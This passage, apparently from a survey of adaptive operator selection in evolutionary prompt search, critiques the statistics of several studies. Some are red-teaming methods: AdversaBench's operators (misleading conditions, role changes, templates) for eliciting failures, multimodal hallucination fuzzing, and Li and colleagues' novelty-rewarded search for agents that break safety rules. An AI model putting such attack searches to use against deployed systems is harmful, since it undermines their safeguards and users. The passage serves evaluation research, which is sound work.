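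Those averages count a failed offspring as zero, because selection discards it. If the reward subtracted the losses instead, and B's failures scored 0.05 below their parents, B would average −0.02 and the search would stop using it. But when the reward depends on the size of gains, one lucky test can make an operator look very good.

It can also be unclear which operator deserves the reward. Ashizawa and colleagues apply the bandit's chosen operator to a prompt that crossover and mutation have just changed. If the result beats the parents, the chosen operator gets all the credit, even if crossover caused the improvement. If the reward depends only on the immediate offspring, an operator also gets no credit for producing a weak text that later becomes a useful parent, as the failed templates in GPTFuzzer did.

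An operator's value can also depend on the text it changes, so Goel and colleagues learn separate operator values for the descendants of each seed template. Separate values can be more accurate, but each one takes longer to learn.

### Five attempts per seed

*AdversaBench* shows how slowly such records can fill. It looks for prompts that a small target model answers wrongly, using five operators:

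- rephrasing the task
- adding a misleading condition
- changing the role
- adding conflicting requirements
- placing the task inside a template

It uses epsilon-greedy selection with ε = 0.2 and keeps a separate favourite operator for each of three task categories. The random choice is among all five operators, including the favourite, so the favourite has a 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 84% chance of being selected and each other operator has a 4% chance.

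At 4%, an operator needs 250 attempts on average to get ten trials. Even ten trials give only a rough estimate, since an operator that works half the time will succeed between three and seven times in about 89% of cases. A seed gets at most five attempts, and the search moves on as soon as one succeeds. If the favourite never changes, the number of seeds needed is as follows:

| Attempts per seed | Seeds needed for ten trials |
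|---|---|
| 5 (the maximum) | 50 |
| 2.4 (the study's average for instruction-following) | 104 |
| 1.1 (the study's average for reasoning and for tool use) | 227 |

The study had 15 seeds per category. At 1.1 attempts per seed, a given neglected operator has about an even chance of never being tried.

Every seed eventually led to a failure, so a better choice of operator could only have reduced the number of attempts. The operator counts cover 30 of the 45 seeds, and those 30 took 46 attempts. Each seed needs at least one attempt, so a perfect choice would have avoided at most 16.

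The results differed by category. Adding a misleading condition worked every time on reasoning and tool-use tasks, but the paper reports an average reward of only 0.33 for it on instruction-following tasks. The paper's other counts suggest an even lower figure. The operator succeeded in nine of 16 attempts, all nine on reasoning or tool-use tasks, so the other seven attempts must have been failures on instruction-following tasks. The 0.33 may include the 15 later seeds. Rephrasing succeeded in all four of its attempts, all on instruction-following tasks. On those tasks, the search had still added a misleading condition almost twice as often as it had rephrased.

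The paper also reports three sequences of operators that always succeeded, such as changing the role twice in a row. But with 46 attempts on 30 seeds, one operator followed another only 16 times, and there are 25 possible pairs. AdversaBench also switches to another generator model from the second attempt on, which the paper describes as producing stronger mutations, so a success on the second attempt may be due to the new generator rather than the sequence. The study did not compare epsilon-greedy choice with a random mix or try other values of ε.

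### RIDER's nine operators

*RIDER* (Dragomirov and Kulin) divides a larger budget, eight generations of 36 offspring each, among nine operators. It picks the operator at random for 10% of the offspring and by Thompson sampling for the rest. The sampling is based on the last five generations and gives more weight to recent results, so that early failures don't count against an operator forever.

The table shows how often each operator's offspring entered the population and how much fitness changed on average.

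| Operator | Accepted | Average change in fitness |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt from the task description | 53.3% | +11.5% |
| New prompt from a list of the best prompts | 47.2% | +8.1% |
| The same, with the list in ranked order | 44.8% | +6.9% |
| Refinement with extra rules and special cases | 21.0% | +3.4% |
| Differential evolution | 18.5% | −0.3% |
| Ordinary mutation | 15.2% | −1.1% |
| Crossover | 12.0% | −2.8% |
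| Crossover after comparing the parents | 11.3% | −1.5% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 1.8% | −8.2% |

The top three operators produced 78% of all improvements. The best of them needs no parent, which makes its average change in fitness hard to interpret. Lamarckian mutation came last, although Promptbreeder depended on it when the problem description was uninformative. The comparison isn't controlled, because the search determined when each operator was used and may have given them parents of different quality.

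The refinement operator produced rare, large gains. About 80% of its outputs lowered fitness, but the others included the detailed prompts that did best on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. In a run on that test, refinement accounted for 46% of operator choices by the fourth generation. Dragomirov and Kulin give no formula for the reward, so it is unclear whether the search was responding to the size of the gains or refinement succeeded more often on this test.

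RIDER beat the strongest of five baselines in all 11 comparisons, by 6.9% to 224%. These results are weak evidence about the choice of operators, because RIDER also feeds errors back to the generator and chooses each answer by a vote over the outputs of five final prompts. The 224% gain was on a task of describing program code, where RIDER's perfect score means its descriptions were practically identical to the reference texts. That would be surprising from better instructions alone, so the score may come from a shortcut.

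The call counts don't match either. Dragomirov and Kulin report about 3,500 calls per task, close to the 3,000 they give for each evolutionary baseline. But RIDER starts with 12 prompts and produces 8 × 36 = 288 more, and testing all 300 on 30 examples takes 9,000 calls. Unless the system skipped many of these tests, it used about three times as many calls as each baseline. The pilot experiments that set the operators' starting shares would add to this total.

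### Whole combinations as options

A search that learns about operators one at a time can miss operators that work only in combination. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a whole combination as one option. It tests models that answer questions about images for hallucinations, which are answers that the image or the known facts do not support. Some operators change the question, for instance by adding irrelevant sentences, and others change the image. Each option specifies which operators to apply and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5.

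The paper describes five operators for text and five for images. If each can be absent or have one of five strengths, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, combinations. For each type of hallucination and question format, the system selects 1,024 combinations and tries each once on four examples. It then makes 16 more trials, usually choosing the combination with the highest sum of its average score and a bonus that favors rarely tried combinations. Finally, it tests the three combinations with the best averages on all the training examples.

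The first pass takes 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 tests and the further trials only 64, so more than 98% of the tests run before the search makes any learned choice. Four examples are also too few to rank the options. If every option caused hallucinations 40% of the time, about 26 of the 1,024 would cause them on all four examples by luck. The 16 further trials could not retest all of these, and the untested ones would keep their perfect averages and could reach the final three. In practice the method is close to a random search with a careful final test.

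The learned combinations raised hallucination rates by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points more than hill climbing did across four models. Hill climbing changes one combination at a time and keeps the changes that help. For a group of 40 training examples, the bandit method needs about 4,300 tests and hill climbing needs at most 750, according to the paper's formulas. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal budgets or test a random mix of the same operators.

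### Learned choice against a random mix

Ashizawa and colleagues ran the clearest test. They extended EvoPrompt with 11 prompt-writing strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or shortening the prompt. A twelfth option leaves the prompt unchanged. Every search produced 500 offspring. The table gives average accuracy on 27 difficult tasks, over three runs each.

| How the search chose a strategy | Differential evolution | Genetic version |
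|---|---|---|
| No added strategies | 48.43 | 48.40 |
| The generator chose from the full list | 52.87 | 51.34 |
| Uniformly at random | 53.87 | 52.89 |
| Thompson sampling | 55.67 | 53.48 |

Adding the strategies and choosing among them at random gained 5.44 points with differential evolution and 4.49 with the genetic version. Choosing with Thompson sampling instead gained another 1.80 and 0.59 points, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more useful operators rather than from learning which to use.

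The advantage looks less certain task by task. With differential evolution, Thompson sampling did better on 18 tasks and worse on 7. About a quarter of its total lead came from one logic task on which its three runs varied widely. With the genetic version, it did better on 12 tasks and worse on 14, so its higher average depends on a few large wins.

Letting the generator choose did worse than choosing at random. Ashizawa and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are biased in their choice of strategies. But letting the generator choose also left half of all prompts unchanged, compared with about one in twelve under random choice, so it may have done worse mainly because it had fewer chances to improve a prompt.

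Two of the red-teaming experiments described earlier showed larger relative gains over random choice. ORFuzz, which also refines its operators' instructions, caused about a third more unjustified refusals. The search by Li and colleagues found violations in about 50% more agent skills, but its random version picked goals as well as operators at random.

A small advantage is not surprising when operators have similar success rates. A search needs roughly 100 trials of each operator for the difference between a 20% and a 10% success rate to be twice its standard error. RIDER's 288 offspring allow only 32 trials for each of nine operators. About five trials each are enough to tell a 50% rate from a 2% one. Learning within a single run can therefore rule out very bad operators quickly, but it will often fail to find the best of several decent ones.

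### Keeping operators that add variety

If the reward is based only on fitness, the bandit can drop an operator that rarely produces a better prompt but keeps the population varied. For example, an operator that changes the subject of a question will usually score worse at first than one that polishes the wording, so the search stops using it. Populations tend to lose variety anyway, and this removes the operator that could restore it.

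One remedy is to guarantee every operator a minimum share of trials, as *GAAPO* recommends. Two of its mutations, which restructured the prompt or split up the task, consistently made prompts worse, but the paper advises keeping them because they might help on another task or lead to useful combinations. But the minimum can be too small to matter. RIDER's 10% of random choices gives each operator 36 × 0.10 / 9 = 0.4 guaranteed trials per generation, or about three in the whole run.

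RIDER also reacts when progress stalls. After two generations with less than 1% improvement, it raises the share of random choices to 25% and increases the generator's temperature. After four, it replaces the worse half of the population with new prompts. But another rule reduces exploration by cutting an operator's chance of selection to almost nothing if its average reward is below 0.3 after ten trials. Dragomirov and Kulin report, without giving figures, that removing any single operator lowered overall performance, which suggests that even the weak ones contribute something. They did not test the remedies for stalling separately.

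Li and colleagues change the reward itself. Their search for agents that break safety rules uses

R = γ × progress + (1 − γ) × novelty,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Progress measures how close the agent came to breaking a rule, in steps of one third. Novelty is the share of features in the agent's recorded behaviour that no earlier run had shown. With γ = 0.5, a request that gets two thirds of the way by a familiar route earns 0.33. One that gets only one third of the way but produces 60% new behaviour earns 0.47, so the operator behind it stays in use.

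This rewards variety in the agent's behaviour rather than in the wording of requests, so an operator can't earn the novelty reward just by producing unusual sentences. The novelty reward shrinks as the search records more kinds of behaviour. The comparison with random choice removes both parts of the reward, so it does not show how much the novelty part contributes.
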